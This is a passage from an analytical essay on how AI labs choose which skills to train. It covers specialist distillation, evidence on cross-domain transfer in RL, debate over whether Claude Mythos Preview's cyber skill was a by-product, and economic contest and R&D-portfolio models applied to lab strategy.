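The teams also depend on one another in some ways. *MOPD* found that teachers must share an origin with the student for training to be stable. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) similarly notes that a teacher's feedback can become unreliable when the teacher and student have diverged too much. The specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) went through different kinds of post-training, but they all came from one base model, and the researchers merged their weights to give the student a better start.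 When a lab moves to a new base model, its teams will probably have to retrain their specialists, though they can reuse the tasks and graders.

The lab also has to decide how much weight to give each teacher. If the web search and creative writing teachers train the student towards conflicting behaviour, the two teams can't set their weights separately. This decision is much like choosing the pretraining mixture, and it gives the lab's leaders another way to favour some skills over others. The lab also has to test the finished model on every skill, because a skill may get worse only after the specialists' work is combined.

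Training specialists could also make the cost of a skill easier to measure. A lab can record the compute, tasks and staff time that went into its mathematics specialist, which gives a fairly clear estimate of part of that skill's incremental cost. The costs of pretraining and distillation would still be shared across skills.

Distillation probably saves labs the most by reducing coordination between teams. Twelve domains form 66 pairs that could interfere with each other, and a team that adds a thirteenth to a joint RL run may have to help rebalance all of them. With distillation, the team can develop its specialist on its own and then add it to the list of teachers. Xiaomi says that new teachers can join without a redesign of the whole pipeline. DeepSeek's system, built to handle an "effectively unbounded" number of teachers, keeps their weights in shared storage and loads them only when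 needed. A lab still has to pay for the thirteenth skill's tasks and training, but adding the skill should disrupt the other twelve teams much less.

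## How much of a model's breadth comes without being paid for?

A model may already be fairly good at a new skill before the lab buys any tasks for it. The better the model already is, the less the lab needs to buy. People who follow the labs closely disagree about how much ability models gain without such purchases.

### General training or one skill at a time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects broad training to produce broad ability. In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he compared today's RL with the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a pattern of house sizes and prices, though not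 very well. Amodei thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds RL environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover every skill.

His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), had argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that labs are adding skills one by one. As evidence, he pointed to the companies that build RL environments and quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes benchmark gains partly to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and answers for those skills. Patel argued that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and concluded that labs expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

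Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that the biologist's job contains many such small tasks, some specific to her laboratory, and that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for each.

Both sides of the dispute expect labs to buy a lot of environments, so the spending can't settle it. Amodei would buy them for variety, while the labs Patel describes would buy them for coverage. A lab might also buy Excel tasks even if it believes its next general model could do without them, because its customers could go to a rival in the meantime. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once rather than have every copy learn them separately. The purchases therefore suggest that targeted training brings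 early returns, but they don't show how much a model would have learned without it.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as we would expect if general training improves most skills. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI reverses these two figures in one place, and gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15.) Some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

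Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation among models. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, though Epoch AI doesn't say how many models that leaves. The first component explains about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, so a model with a high value on this component tends to score well on all of those benchmarks.

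Human test scores show a similar pattern, with a first component that typically explains 40–60% of the variance. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what it means. The pattern for AI models may look stronger than it is, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models.

The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. It is high for models that are good at operating computers and other agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, relative to their general ability. A colleague of the post's author looked at the weights and said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The author called the component "Claudiness" and noted that it fits Anthropic's apparent priorities.

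The post describes two worlds that could produce the large first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a lab that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so labs do the work for each. The author sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

We can't use correlations to tell these cases apart. Suppose, for example, that three labs have budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units, and their models start with 20 points on each of ten skills.

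- **Deep world:** Each unit goes into general training and adds one point to every skill. The labs score 30, 40 and 50 on everything.
- **Contingent world:** Each unit goes to a single skill and adds ten points to that skill alone. The labs divide their budgets evenly among the ten skills and again score 30, 40 and 50 on everything.

Any two skills are perfectly correlated in both worlds. The difference between the worlds shows only when a lab changes what it pays for. If the richest lab stopped paying for coding in the contingent world, its coding score would drop from 50 to 20 and its other scores would stay the same. The lab couldn't make this cut in the deep world, because it has no separate coding budget there.

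Differences in release date cause the same problem as differences in spending, because newer models tend to have had more compute, text and purchased tasks. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test. Comparing models of the same age and size would help, but those models may still have had task-specific training in the same fields.

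The number of components also depends on the tests. *ADELE technical blog* describes two analyses from 2023, one that found three factors behind language models' scores and another that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that aren't diverse enough.

### Training on one skill and testing the others

Experiments can avoid these problems by training copies of the same model on different skills. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 tasks from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They used RL to train a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each domain, and another copy on all 18,000 tasks. They repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model.

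Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on something else, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables without training on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the base models were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL could bring those skills out. Other researchers have improved Qwen models' mathematics with random or even wrong rewards. So when a model improves at mathematics after training on logic puzzles, the puzzles may have contributed little.

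The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. If this holds for larger models, a lab that chooses tasks to lead in one skill could lose some of the improvement it would otherwise get in other skills without spending on them.

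Cheng and colleagues also trained models on all 92,000 of their tasks, which cover six domains, and compared them with two series of models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics. The table shows the score of whichever mathematics-focused model did better.

| Benchmark | Related tasks in the six-domain training | 7B, six domains | 7B, mathematics | 32B, six domains | 32B, mathematics |
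|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | Same kind of puzzle | 39.4 | 1.0 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| HiTab (tables) | Same dataset | 74.2 | 54.1 | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| FinQA (financial tables) | Other table questions | 34.7 | 37.6 | 46.1 | 45.4 |
| CRUXEval-I (working out a program's input) | Similar program tasks | 61.7 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | None | 35.8 | 36.7 | 55.5 | 55.3 |

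The comparison is loose because the models differ in more than their mix of domains, but the six-domain models gained most on the kinds of task they had been trained on. Training on two sets of table questions hardly helped with a third. The larger model did improve on CRUXEval-I, so bigger models may generalise better from similar tasks. On unfamiliar instructions, the extra variety made almost no difference at either size. Amodei could reply that six domains are still as narrow as the fan fiction GPT-1 was trained on.

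The training method also affects how much transfers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics. One copy learned from worked solutions that a larger model had written, and another used RL with a reward for the right answer. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Before | After worked solutions | After RL |
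|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Training on worked solutions and training with RL gave similar results in mathematics, but training on worked solutions damaged several other skills, while RL mostly improved them. Huan and colleagues saw the same tendency when they tested more than 20 existing open models.

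They summarise the transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × average relative gain on other benchmarks ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

For the RL model, the published index is 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. These figures make transfer look broader than it was, because they use relative gains (the increase divided by the original score) and two benchmarks, ACPBench and CoQA, started very low. The rise on ACPBench counts as a gain of 511%. Without ACPBench, the index for reasoning tasks would be about 15, and without CoQA, the other index would be about 5. The low starting scores may also mean that the base model wasn't answering in the expected form, in which case some of the gain wasn't a new skill.

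Huan and colleagues think RL preserves other skills because it changes the model less. On mathematics problems, RL shifted the model's internal activity less than half as far as training on worked solutions did. But the shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2) on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, so this explanation seems incomplete.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), transfer also depended on the domain, but the pattern partly differed from what Cheng and colleagues found. Training on mathematics helped every other domain tested, and general reasoning gained from every kind of training. SQL, a language for querying databases, was the most isolated domain. Mathematics was the hardest to improve through training on other domains, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found it one of the easiest.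 The difficulty of the problems could explain this, since Cheng and colleagues also saw less transfer to hard mathematics. The 2026 results are also mathematical bounds on accuracy for compressed models, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary test scores.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found more transfer in the other direction. Models trained on chat prompts, with another model scoring their answers, improved at mathematics nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with an answer checker. Training with an answer checker improved performance on open-ended tasks much less, and the gains levelled off whichever prompts the researchers used. But these models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered without long reasoning, so Anthropic's larger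 models may behave differently.

Labs could use such measurements to decide which tasks to buy. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a training schedule that favours domains whose updates also help the others. With such a schedule, a mathematics task could be worth buying even for a lab that cared little about mathematics, whereas gains in SQL would have to justify most of the cost of a SQL task.

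### Was Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill free?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at attacking software. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

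Mythos Preview's developers write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

Taken literally, this rules out training tasks that rewarded the model for breaking into software, but not heavy spending on coding, which was one of Anthropic's main priorities. Understanding why a program fails helps with both fixing and attacking it, and Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made the model better at both. The cyber skill may therefore have cost nothing extra while still depending on very expensive work on coding. A lab that spent the same money on medicine presumably wouldn't have gained the cyber skill.

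The statement also leaves it unclear whether Mythos Preview was trained for defensive work. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) likewise describes Claude's earlier cyber skills as by-products of general development, but adds that a small research team worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find weaknesses in code, patch them and test simulated systems. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Mythos Preview had similar training, its skill at finding weaknesses was not purely a by-product, even if its skill at exploiting them was.

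Beren Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks. He argues that such tasks suit RL almost perfectly, because there is plenty of software to practise on and it is easy to check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had coding environments and tests of its models' cyber skills, which it could have turned into training tasks. In his experience, a sudden jump in one skill usually comes from targeted training. He calls this speculative and has no inside information.

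Carlini and colleagues are in a much better position to know, though Anthropic has a reason to avoid seeming to train models to attack computers. Millidge shows that direct training would have been feasible, but the jump is evidence of direct training only if skills rarely jump without it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The clearest advance was in writing exploits. It was harder to tell how much better the model had become at finding weaknesses, partly because companies were spending more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor weakness and four false alarms from the model.

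The clearest jump came in the kind of skill that Anthropic had avoided training in Sonnet 4.5. This fits the by-product account if Anthropic kept to that policy, but the support is weak because earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses and had less room to improve at that.

According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The difference suggests that later training mattered a lot, as Millidge thinks, but doesn't show whether that training included cyberattacks or just more coding.

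### What uneven skills can tell us

If one general ability drives progress, a new model should improve at most skills, including ones that nobody paid for. If labs add skills separately, the model should improve sharply where its lab bought tasks and much less elsewhere, and labs with different priorities should produce models with different strengths.

Several results fit the skill-by-skill explanation. In Epoch AI's analysis, which covers models up to 2025, Claude models were relatively good at operating computers and relatively poor at advanced mathematics. Millidge thinks Mythos Preview's results show huge gains in cyber skills, large ones in coding and smaller ones in most other areas. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, says the model wasn't even better at biology than the previous one and calls it "tuned to particular things". Mowshowitz replies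 that a model can be a big step towards general intelligence without scoring higher on every test.

A general ability could also produce uneven results, though, because pretraining text covers some subjects far more than others and some tasks may be harder for this kind of model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces Epoch AI's single scale with four skill axes because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. This is evidence against a single ability, but not evidence that labs paid for each of the four.

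The benchmarks also distort comparisons between capabilities. A model that already scores 95% on a science test can't score much higher, even if it gets much better at science. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would make models look more uneven than they are.

Uneven performance across skills is better evidence that spending matters when a lab's strengths match what it spent money on. If two labs had similar base models and only one bought tasks for a skill, a lead in that skill would suggest that the tasks helped. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" finding comes closest to this comparison, but the labs' base models differ too, and Epoch AI inferred Anthropic's priorities from the company's public reputation, not from its budget.

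### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A lab could answer the question much more directly by leaving out one skill at a time. It would start with one base model and, say, twenty sets of training tasks. One copy of the model would train on all twenty sets. Twenty other copies would each train on nineteen, with a different skill left out each time and the same total amount of training. For each skill, the lab could then calculate:

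free share = (score without that skill's tasks − score before RL) ÷ (score with all the tasks − score before RL)

If a model scored 20% on spreadsheets before RL, 60% after RL on all tasks, and 50% after RL without spreadsheet tasks, the free share of the gain would be 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If it scored only 25% without those tasks, the free share would be 12.5%. The formula excludes the original 20%, which also required no spreadsheet tasks in RL, so the free share of the whole skill is larger.

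The lab should repeat this with five, ten and forty skills. If Amodei is right, the free share should rise as training becomes more varied, as it did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. If Patel is right, it should stay low, especially for tasks that depend on a particular company's software or habits.

Closely related skills need a further comparison. Anthropic could test its account of Mythos Preview by removing all security tasks from training but keeping coding, then removing coding as well. If the model could still write exploits after the first removal but not after the second, the skill would be a by-product of training on coding rather than of training in general.

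Pretraining is harder to control for, because the base model may already have seen similar tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. A lab knows much more about that data, and it could also write a new program with its own commands, keep it off the internet, and test how well the model uses it.

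Cheng and colleagues trained on single domains and on all six together, but not on five at a time. Each of their full-sized runs took 160 chips about three days, or roughly $23,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so six more runs, each leaving out one domain, would cost around $140,000. A university group might be able to afford that, though the results might not hold for frontier models. A frontier lab could run the experiment on a small model of its own first, and would have a commercial reason to do so, since it could stop buying tasks in domains where the free share was high.

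## Why would a large budget and strong rivals lead a lab to pursue many skills?

General training partly develops most skills at no extra cost, so a lab has to decide which ones are worth paying to improve further. Economists have studied similar decisions by advertisers, drug companies and inventors. Their models help separate the effect of a large budget from that of a strong rival, which are easy to confuse because the leading AI labs have both.

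### A lab with no rivals

Suppose a lab can pay to improve its model at coding, office work and law. If it spends xᵢ on skill i, the improvement is worth this much to the lab (the numbers are invented):

valueᵢ = aᵢ · ln(1 + xᵢ)

Here a is 60 for coding, 30 for office work and 10 for law. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so each extra unit of money adds less value. The first unit spent on coding is worth 41.6 and the eleventh is worth 5.2.

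A skill's marginal return is the rate at which its value grows with spending, which for this formula is aᵢ ÷ (1 + xᵢ). If the return is higher in coding than in office work, the lab gains by moving money to coding, which lowers the return there and raises it in office work, until the two are equal. So at the best split, every funded skill has the same marginal return, and a skill gets nothing if even its first bit of money would return less than that.

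| Budget | Coding | Office work | Law | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 97 | 59 | 29 | 9 | 1 |

Coding starts with a return of 60, so it gets all the money until its return falls to 30, at a budget of 1. From there the lab funds coding and office work together until both return 10, at a budget of 7. Any larger budget funds all three skills, with 1 + xᵢ proportional to aᵢ. For a budget of 17, the three values of 1 + xᵢ add up to 17 + 3 = 20, so they are 12, 6 and 2. The lab therefore spends 11 on coding, 5 on office work and 1 on the third skill.

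A bigger budget therefore leads to more breadth even without a rival. At a budget of 17, though, law adds little. The lab gets 209.8 in total with all three skills and 207.7 if it drops law and divides the money between the other two. If law first required spending more than about 0.4 on a grader and some simulated software, the lab would do better to skip it. At a budget of 97, law would be worth a set-up cost of up to 13.5. The budget is less than six times larger, but the set-up cost worth paying is about 33 times larger, because the money has few better uses left.

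This assumes that the lab has no better use for its money than the three skills. Suppose it could also spend on larger general training runs, which returned 12 per unit however much it spent. It would then spend 4 units on coding, 1.5 on office work, and the rest on general training. Law would get nothing, however large the budget. So a large budget leads the lab to target more skills only if general training also has diminishing returns.

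### Sharing a base model

It may also be cheaper to develop several skills together. John Panzar and Robert Willig, in work published in 1981, called such savings economies of scope. They exist for products A and B if

cost(A and B together) < cost(A alone) + cost(B alone)

Suppose a base model costs 80 and each skill costs another 5. Three companies that each built a base model and added one skill would spend 255 in total. One lab that added all three skills to a single base model would spend 95. If the skills brought in 60, 30 and 10, none of the three companies would cover its costs, but the lab would make a profit of 5. In this example, the lab can afford an expensive base model only because it sells several skills. Pursuing many skills may therefore be a reason for large budgets as well as a result of them.

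There is some evidence of economies of scope in drug research. In *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers*, Henderson and Cockburn (1996) found in internal company data that larger research efforts were more productive. They attributed this partly to scale and partly to diverse portfolios, which let a company use knowledge from its other projects and from outside.

The evidence for scope seems firmer than the evidence for scale. In their 1993 working paper *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, Henderson and Cockburn studied ten major companies and found no increasing returns to scale, either for whole companies or for single research programmes. They did find three benefits of running a programme inside a larger and more diversified research effort, including shared fixed costs.

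A shared base model is a shared fixed cost, and transfer between skills resembles the flow of knowledge between drug programmes. But skills that share a model's weights can interfere with one another, whereas a heart drug doesn't get worse when its maker adds a cancer drug. If combining the three skills in the example added 10 in testing and retraining costs, the lab would lose 5, even though it would still spend far less than three separate companies would.

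Spillovers between companies further complicate the comparison. Henderson and Cockburn (1993) also studied these in their working paper, and suggest that they may have substantially raised research productivity. An AI lab can likewise learn from its rivals' publications or their models' outputs, so it may benefit from work on other skills without a broad programme of its own.

Economies of scope also don't explain why one company should develop all the skills. Chi and colleagues trained their spreadsheet model on Alibaba's Qwen3 without paying for its pretraining, and a legal startup could do the same. The startup would be at a disadvantage mainly if the best base models were closed and their owners didn't let outsiders train them further. In that case, a leading lab could add law for 5, while the startup would have to use a weaker base model or pay to pretrain its own.

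### A rival with the same budget

In a contest model, rivals spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance or share depends on how much it spends relative to the others. Suppose two labs each have 100 to spend on three markets, and that customers will spend 60 on coding, 30 on office work and 10 on law whatever the labs do. If a lab spends xᵢ on a market and its rival spends yᵢ, the lab earns

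revenueᵢ = Vᵢ · xᵢ ÷ (xᵢ + yᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the market's total worth. The marginal return is Vᵢ · yᵢ ÷ (xᵢ + yᵢ)², or Vᵢ ÷ 4xᵢ when the two labs spend the same amount. It must again be equal in all three markets, so spending has to be proportional to the market's worth. Each lab spends 60, 30 and 10, takes half of every market and earns 50. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can earn more by changing its own plan alone. Lawrence Friedman published the proportional rule in 1958 for companies that divide their advertising budgets among several markets.

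Now suppose one lab leaves the law market and divides its 100 between coding and office work in the same two-to-one proportion, spending 66.7 and 33.3. Its share of both markets rises to 66.7 ÷ 126.7, or 52.6%, but its total earnings fall to 47.4 because it loses 5 in law and gains only 2.4 in the other two markets.

Leaving would pay if it also saved the lab a fixed cost of more than 2.6 for being in the law market. For a market worth V out of the total of 100, this threshold is 50V ÷ (200 − V), or roughly a quarter of V when the market is small. At the prices discussed earlier, 6,000 tasks for a new skill might cost about $20 million, including the compute to train on them. If all of that were a fixed cost, a lab in this position should stay in any small market worth more than about $80 million to the two labs together. Many professions are probably worth more than that.

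The threshold is higher if the rival can respond. Suppose the labs announce which markets they will enter before they divide their money. If one stays out of law, the other can take the whole law market by spending very little there and put the rest of its money into coding and office work. The lab that stayed out then earns only 45, so staying out is more profitable only if the fixed cost is above 5.

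A lab with no rival would stay in the law market until the fixed cost reached 10, because it would have all the customers. In this model, rivalry makes labs spend much more on each skill but makes small markets less attractive to enter. This fits poorly with the idea that strong rivals lead labs to pursue many skills. The formula exaggerates the point, since it gives a lone lab the whole market however bad its model is at law. Still, a rival makes a market less attractive to enter by taking some of its customers.

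Competition can encourage a lab to offer more skills if customers want a single supplier. Suppose that by leaving law, the lab also lost 5% of its income from coding and office work, because some law firms took all their business to the rival. The lab's income would fall from 47.4 to 45.0, and the threshold would rise from 2.6 to 5, even if the rival didn't change its spending. A lab without rivals wouldn't lose this income, because its customers would have no other supplier. This seems the most plausible way for competition to push a lab into skills it would otherwise ignore.

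### When rivalry narrows a lab's effort

When one lab has a larger budget than the other, both still divide their money among markets in proportion to what each market is worth, but the poorer lab has much less reason to stay in a small market.

| Lab's budget | Rival's budget | Income from all three markets | Income after leaving law | Fixed cost above which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 47.4 | 2.6 |
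| 100 | 25 | 80 | 73.5 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 100 | 20 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

The richer lab can justify a fixed cost 15 times as high as the poorer one can. Only relative budgets matter here, so if both labs doubled their spending, their shares and the thresholds would stay the same. Without a rival, by contrast, any increase in a lab's budget favours breadth. Larger budgets across the industry may therefore lead to fewer new skills than we would expect from looking at one lab alone.

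Small leads may also bring large rewards, for example if most programmers choose the best coding model even when the second best is nearly as good. If market shares depended on the square of spending, the threshold for two equal labs would fall from 2.6 to about 0.3. With a power of 2.2 instead of 2, leaving law would be worthwhile even if law had no fixed cost, because the lab would gain slightly more in the other two markets than the 5 it gave up in law.

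In the extreme case, whoever spends more on a market gets all of it. This is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The proportional plan no longer works, because against a rival that spends 60, 30 and 10, a lab could spend 64, 33 and 3 and win the first two markets, which are together worth 90. Any predictable plan can be beaten this way, so each side has to vary its allocation at random.

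In 2006, Brian Roberson solved the case where the battlefields are equally valuable and the budgets differ. If two labs with budgets of 20 and 10 compete over ten markets, the richer lab enters every market and spends a random amount between 0 and 4 on each. The poorer lab stays out of each market half the time and otherwise spends a random amount in the same range. This concentration lets it match the richer lab's spending, on average, in the markets it enters. It wins a quarter of the markets on average, less than its one-third share of total spending.

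So a lab facing a richer rival may be right to drop a field altogether. OpenAI gave a mainly technical explanation for closing Sora, but either of these models could also explain why a lab short of compute would give up one field to defend others.

### Why rivals may choose similar projects

A lab chooses methods as well as skills, and it can't be sure that a method will work. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100, and any given method works half the time. If both use the same method, they succeed or fail together, and each can expect 25. If one switches to an unrelated method, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 50% to 75%, and each can expect 37.5. The switch adds 25 in total, but half of that goes to the rival. If the unrelated method costs 20 more, the lab won't switch, even though the two labs together would gain 5.

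Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) make the general version of this argument in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. In their model, two equally capable companies choose research projects, society benefits only from the better result, and the company with that result gets all the benefit. They found that competing companies choose projects that are too similar and so duplicate each other's work.

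The result depends on Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that more unusual projects cost more. Without that extra cost, each company would choose a project as different from the other's as possible, which would also be best for society. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise concluded that neither companies nor society prefer similar projects as such. The assumption seems reasonable for AI labs, since a lab that tries a new architecture can't reuse all of its training software and will find fewer people with the right experience.

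Dasgupta and Maskin also found that companies spend too much on improving their expected results. If a better result means an earlier one, the companies move too fast. Each pays for a better chance of coming first, although society gains nothing from the loser's effort. This part of the model assumes that the two companies' results are independent.

Competition can also make companies take too many risks. In one of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, a company has a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its rival can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6. The average is 4.5 either way.

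The rival wins half the time with either project, but a win is worth more with the riskier one, which has the wider range of results. Choosing it raises the rival's expected prize from 2.33 to 2.61, a gain of 0.28. The other company loses 0.06, because it now sometimes loses even with a very good result. Society gains the difference, 0.22. If the riskier project cost 0.25 more, the rival would still choose it, and society would be slightly worse off. Dasgupta and Maskin's general version of this conclusion requires that very good results be reasonably likely.

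A lab could therefore take more risk without choosing a more original project, by copying its rivals' general approach and making risky choices within it.

Unlike models that predict duplication, *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that more intense competition between companies increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication. A merger reduces both variety and duplication. The effect of "more competition" therefore depends on whether it means more labs or tougher rivalry among the same labs. A new lab may add both new projects and copies of old ones, while tougher rivalry may give existing labs a stronger reason to do something different.

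### Racing for quick results

In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) identify two ways in which companies choose the wrong projects. They race for easy projects that are less valuable, and they work on difficult ones where they can keep more of the value for themselves. Competition could therefore make innovation too incremental or too radical, depending on which effect is stronger.

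They argue that patents and prizes may not help, because these reward the inventions that companies make and ignore the ones they could have made instead. In an earlier version of the abstract, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they warned that such policies may be worse than no policy.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) shows how the number of rivals affects the race. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, and inventing one halves the value of the other. Developing the vaccine first gives a total value of 10 + 3 = 13, compared with 6 + 5 = 11 if the drug comes first, but the vaccine is harder to develop.

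Suppose a company working on the drug is twice as likely to succeed in any given month as one working on the vaccine. Assume also that the companies don't mind waiting, and that everyone moves on to the second project once someone has finished the first. We can then compare what one company expects from working on the vaccine with the others and from switching to the drug alone:

| Companies | Stay with the vaccine | Switch to the drug |
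|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.43 |

With two companies, both work on the vaccine. With four or more, any one of them would rather switch to the drug, because each has only a small chance of finishing the vaccine first, while the drug offers a quick prize that nobody else is pursuing. Taking that prize also reduces what the vaccine will be worth to the others.

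If the vaccine stands for a new training method and the drug for a small improvement to an existing AI system, the example closely resembles the worry that rivalry makes labs short-sighted. In the model, the problem gets worse when a field becomes more lucrative, because higher rewards attract more companies. Companies still want to switch even if they receive the full social value of everything they invent.

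Using data on pharmaceutical companies from the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, Bryan and colleagues estimate that 74% more companies would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds in the best allocation. When they assumed that companies earned the full social value of their inventions, only 10.2% of the vaccine gap remained. Most of the gap therefore came from companies' inability to collect the full value of a vaccine, and only a small part came from racing.

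### Crowded and neglected problems

The total supply of research may be hard to increase quickly, because only so many people can run a large RL project and the number of chips is limited in the short run. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) assumes a fixed number of researchers who choose among problems of different value. In this model, there is no overall excess of research, but too many researchers work on the problems with the highest returns and too few on the others.

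As a simple example, suppose a problem has a 3/8 chance of being solved if one researcher works on it and a 1/2 chance if two do. These chances come from Hopenhayn and Squintani. Suppose also that one problem is worth 30 and another 15, which are invented values. If two researchers both work on the better problem, they produce 15 on average, or 7.5 each. If they split up, they produce 16.9 on average, but the one working on the lesser problem gets only 5.6, so both choose the better problem.

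The paper's second reason for crowding is that an unsolved problem has value because someone can solve it later, but nobody owns it. A researcher who leaves a good problem for later shares the benefit with rivals, so competition uses up the good problems too early. In the paper's example, the problems are worth 3 and 1. Over one period, the total is the same whether or not the researchers split up. Over two periods, splitting up is slightly better (2.55 compared with 2.50) because it leaves the good problem available more often.

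Estimates of the resulting loss depend heavily on the assumptions. If researchers can't move after solving a problem, the best allocation is at most about 20% better than the competitive one in Hopenhayn and Squintani's example. If they can move and new problems keep arriving, the competitive outcome may be worth only 28% of the best one, or about 17% when moving costs very little. But if moving costs nothing and extra researchers don't get in one another's way, competition is efficient, because everyone works on the best problem first, as society would want. I wouldn't rely on any of these figures for AI labs, but the prediction of crowding doesn't depend on them.

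In this model, a problem can offer a high return because it is easy or because it is valuable. So if labs favor coding because programs can grade it cheaply, the model predicts that they will crowd into coding even if other skills are just as valuable. The model also assumes very many small competitors. A lab that does a large part of the world's research in a field would bear more of the losses from the crowding it causes, and should be more willing to spread its effort.

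### What the models predict about labs

The models lead to several predictions that we could check against what labs do:

- As a lab's budget grows relative to its rivals' budgets, it should add skills with smaller markets. A lab that falls behind financially should drop those first.
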